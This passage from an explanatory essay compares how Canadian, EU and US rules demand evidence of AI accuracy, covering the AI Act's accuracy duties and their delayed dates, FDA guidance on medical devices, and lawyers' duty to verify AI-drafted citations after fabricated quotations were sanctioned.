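Later litigation has moved slowly. Schofield (2025), in *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive*, reports on a case brought by Indigenous women who say the Service rates their risk too high. In March 2025 the appeal court upheld a refusal to let them sue as a group, but allowed the lead plaintiff to amend the claim. Researchers have begun the kind of study the Supreme Court wanted. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026) examines two tools in Quebec, testing whether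 individual questions work differently for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men and how well the scores predict reoffending.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to measure and disclose accuracy before any lawsuit. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in areas such as hiring and education. A general chatbot that answers a tenant's question would not normally count as high-risk.

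*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The developer must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure because the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose. A developer could meet the duty to declare a level by reporting a single average.

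Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train and test a system to reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, to the extent its purpose makes this necessary. A company selling a sepsis model to European hospitals would therefore have difficulty relying only on American records, but the provision does not require local validation at each hospital that buys the model.

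The European Commission's text of *Article 13* lists the information that the instructions must give a hospital or other user. Paragraph 3(b) includes the tested and expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. A maker that knew its model performed worse at specialist referral centres would have to disclose this. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the system's performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is intended to be used. Under *Annex IV*, the technical documentation that developers prepare for regulators must give both the overall accuracy and the accuracy for these "specific persons or groups of persons".

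### What "specific persons" means

Frohnapfel and colleagues read "specific persons" as individuals, which would make a developer's report incomplete if it gave only averages and subgroup results. They propose giving hospitals and other users a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for every person the system assesses. A hospital could then decline to use the output for a patient about whom the models disagreed.

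They acknowledge that the Act does not explain how to choose the individuals, and that a developer cannot know in advance which patients a hospital will treat. They doubt that it would make sense to evaluate particular people during development, and accept that their proposal goes beyond what the Act currently requires of users. They present the conflict ratio as one possible way to comply.

On the narrower reading, the phrase refers to categories of people, such as children or patients with kidney disease. The rest of the Act supports this reading. Annex IV also requires developers to explain their design assumptions about the "persons or groups of persons" for whom they intend the system. At the design stage, developers can know only what kinds of people those will be. Article 10 requires data with appropriate statistical properties for the same persons or groups, and a single patient has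 no such properties. Frohnapfel and colleagues quote Article 13 and Annex IV with an ellipsis in place of "or groups of persons", which makes their reading look more natural than it does in the full text.

Their best argument is that "specific persons" would add nothing if it meant the same as "groups of persons". But the words could still have a use on the narrower reading, for instance where a developer adapts a device to one known patient. Courts seem more likely to adopt the narrower reading. Even if they adopted the wider one, a hospital could learn from a conflict ratio only how stable an output was, not whether it was right.

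No court is likely to settle the question soon, because the duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, giving late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons. The text of *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates, citing Article 113(c) of the Act:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by use
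- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products covered by the safety laws in Annex I

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain in the high-risk regime and have the later date. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

The missing standards are supposed to specify how developers measure accuracy, and a developer who follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. They could settle in practice whether a breakdown by age and sex is enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Patients who want figures for their own hospital could also object to the delay, but because they want the Act to demand more.

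### Medical software in the United States

American rules on medical AI rely more on recommendations and disclosure. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that developers report performance for relevant subgroups of patients as well as overall, describe where their test data came from, and plan how to monitor a device after release. Draft guidance does not bind developers. They can also report results from several test sites without testing the device at the hospital that buys it.

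In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how developers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline over time. The request did not require any hospital or developer to measure local accuracy.

Under a 2016 statute, certain programs that advise clinicians are not regulated as devices if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and is not meant to rely primarily on it. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. The exemption requires that the clinician be able to check each output, but does not require anyone to check it. The experiments on doctors who saw wrong AI advice suggest that doctors would miss many errors.

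A separate federal rule, published in January 2024, required makers of certified health record systems to give hospitals and other users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, starting in 2025. These included the tool's intended use, its training data, how well it performed in testing, and whether anyone had tested it on data from elsewhere. The rule did not require an external test, so a maker without one could state that the information was unavailable. Even that statement would have been useful to a hospital considering the first Epic sepsis model, whose published accuracy came from the company's own tests.

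In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, often called "model cards", as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. A hospital buying software in late 2026 should check whether the requirements still apply. It can also require the same disclosures in its contract, along with the right to test the tool on its own patients before paying for it.

### Why lawyers must check every citation

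Lawyers cannot excuse an error in a court filing by pointing to the average accuracy of the AI tool that made it. American lawyers are responsible for what they sign, even if another person or an AI tool drafted it. The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, applied this rule to AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers must review AI-generated material, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court. The opinion is advisory, but most states have adopted some form of the professional duties it interprets.

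In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated (*Noland v. Land of the Free*). He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and had not read the result before filing it. The court stated that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications.

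Arithmetic supports a strict rule. If a tool gets 99% of quotations right and its errors are independent, a brief with 23 quotations has about a 21% chance of containing at least one error. At GPT-5.4's accuracy in the Colombian study, where it got 90.3% of citations right, the chance would be about 90%.

The same bar association opinion accepts a success rate for other work. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller sample of contracts and found them accurate. By the rule of three, 60 summaries with no errors are still consistent with 50 wrong ones in the next 1,000. That error rate may be tolerable in a first review of old contracts, but much less so when a client's decision to buy a company depends on one clause.

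### Average, group or single output

The table sorts the rules by the most specific evidence they demand.

| Evidence | Rule | Who must provide it |
|---|---|---|
| An average | The EU duty to declare a level of accuracy | Developer |
| A figure for a group or setting | The EU duty on "specific persons or groups of persons", on the narrower reading | Developer |
| | Canada's duty to research risk tools for Indigenous prisoners | Prison service |
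| | The FDA's draft advice on subgroups (not binding) | Developer |
| Reasons specific to the case | Wisconsin's limits on COMPAS | Sentencing judge |
| A check of the single output | The duty to verify court citations | Lawyer who signs |

The US disclosure rule is hard to place in the table because it makes developers disclose whatever evidence they have without requiring any particular kind.

Some of the variation is reasonable, because some outputs are easier to check than others. A lawyer can check a quotation against the judgment in a few minutes, but a judge at sentencing cannot check a forecast of reoffending, since the outcome is not yet known. For such forecasts, a rule can require only good evidence about similar people and attention to facts that the score leaves out. Canada's approach to the missing research is therefore better than Wisconsin's, as both places lacked a study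 of the relevant population and Wisconsin's warning would not lead to one.

Medical images lie between these cases. A direct check is often possible, but it can be slow, expensive or risky, and none of the rules in the table specifies when a hospital should do one. A single rule for every clear X-ray would not suit both a patient with sudden chest pain and a patient with no symptoms. The doctor decides when to check and remains responsible for competent care whatever accuracy the developer has declared.
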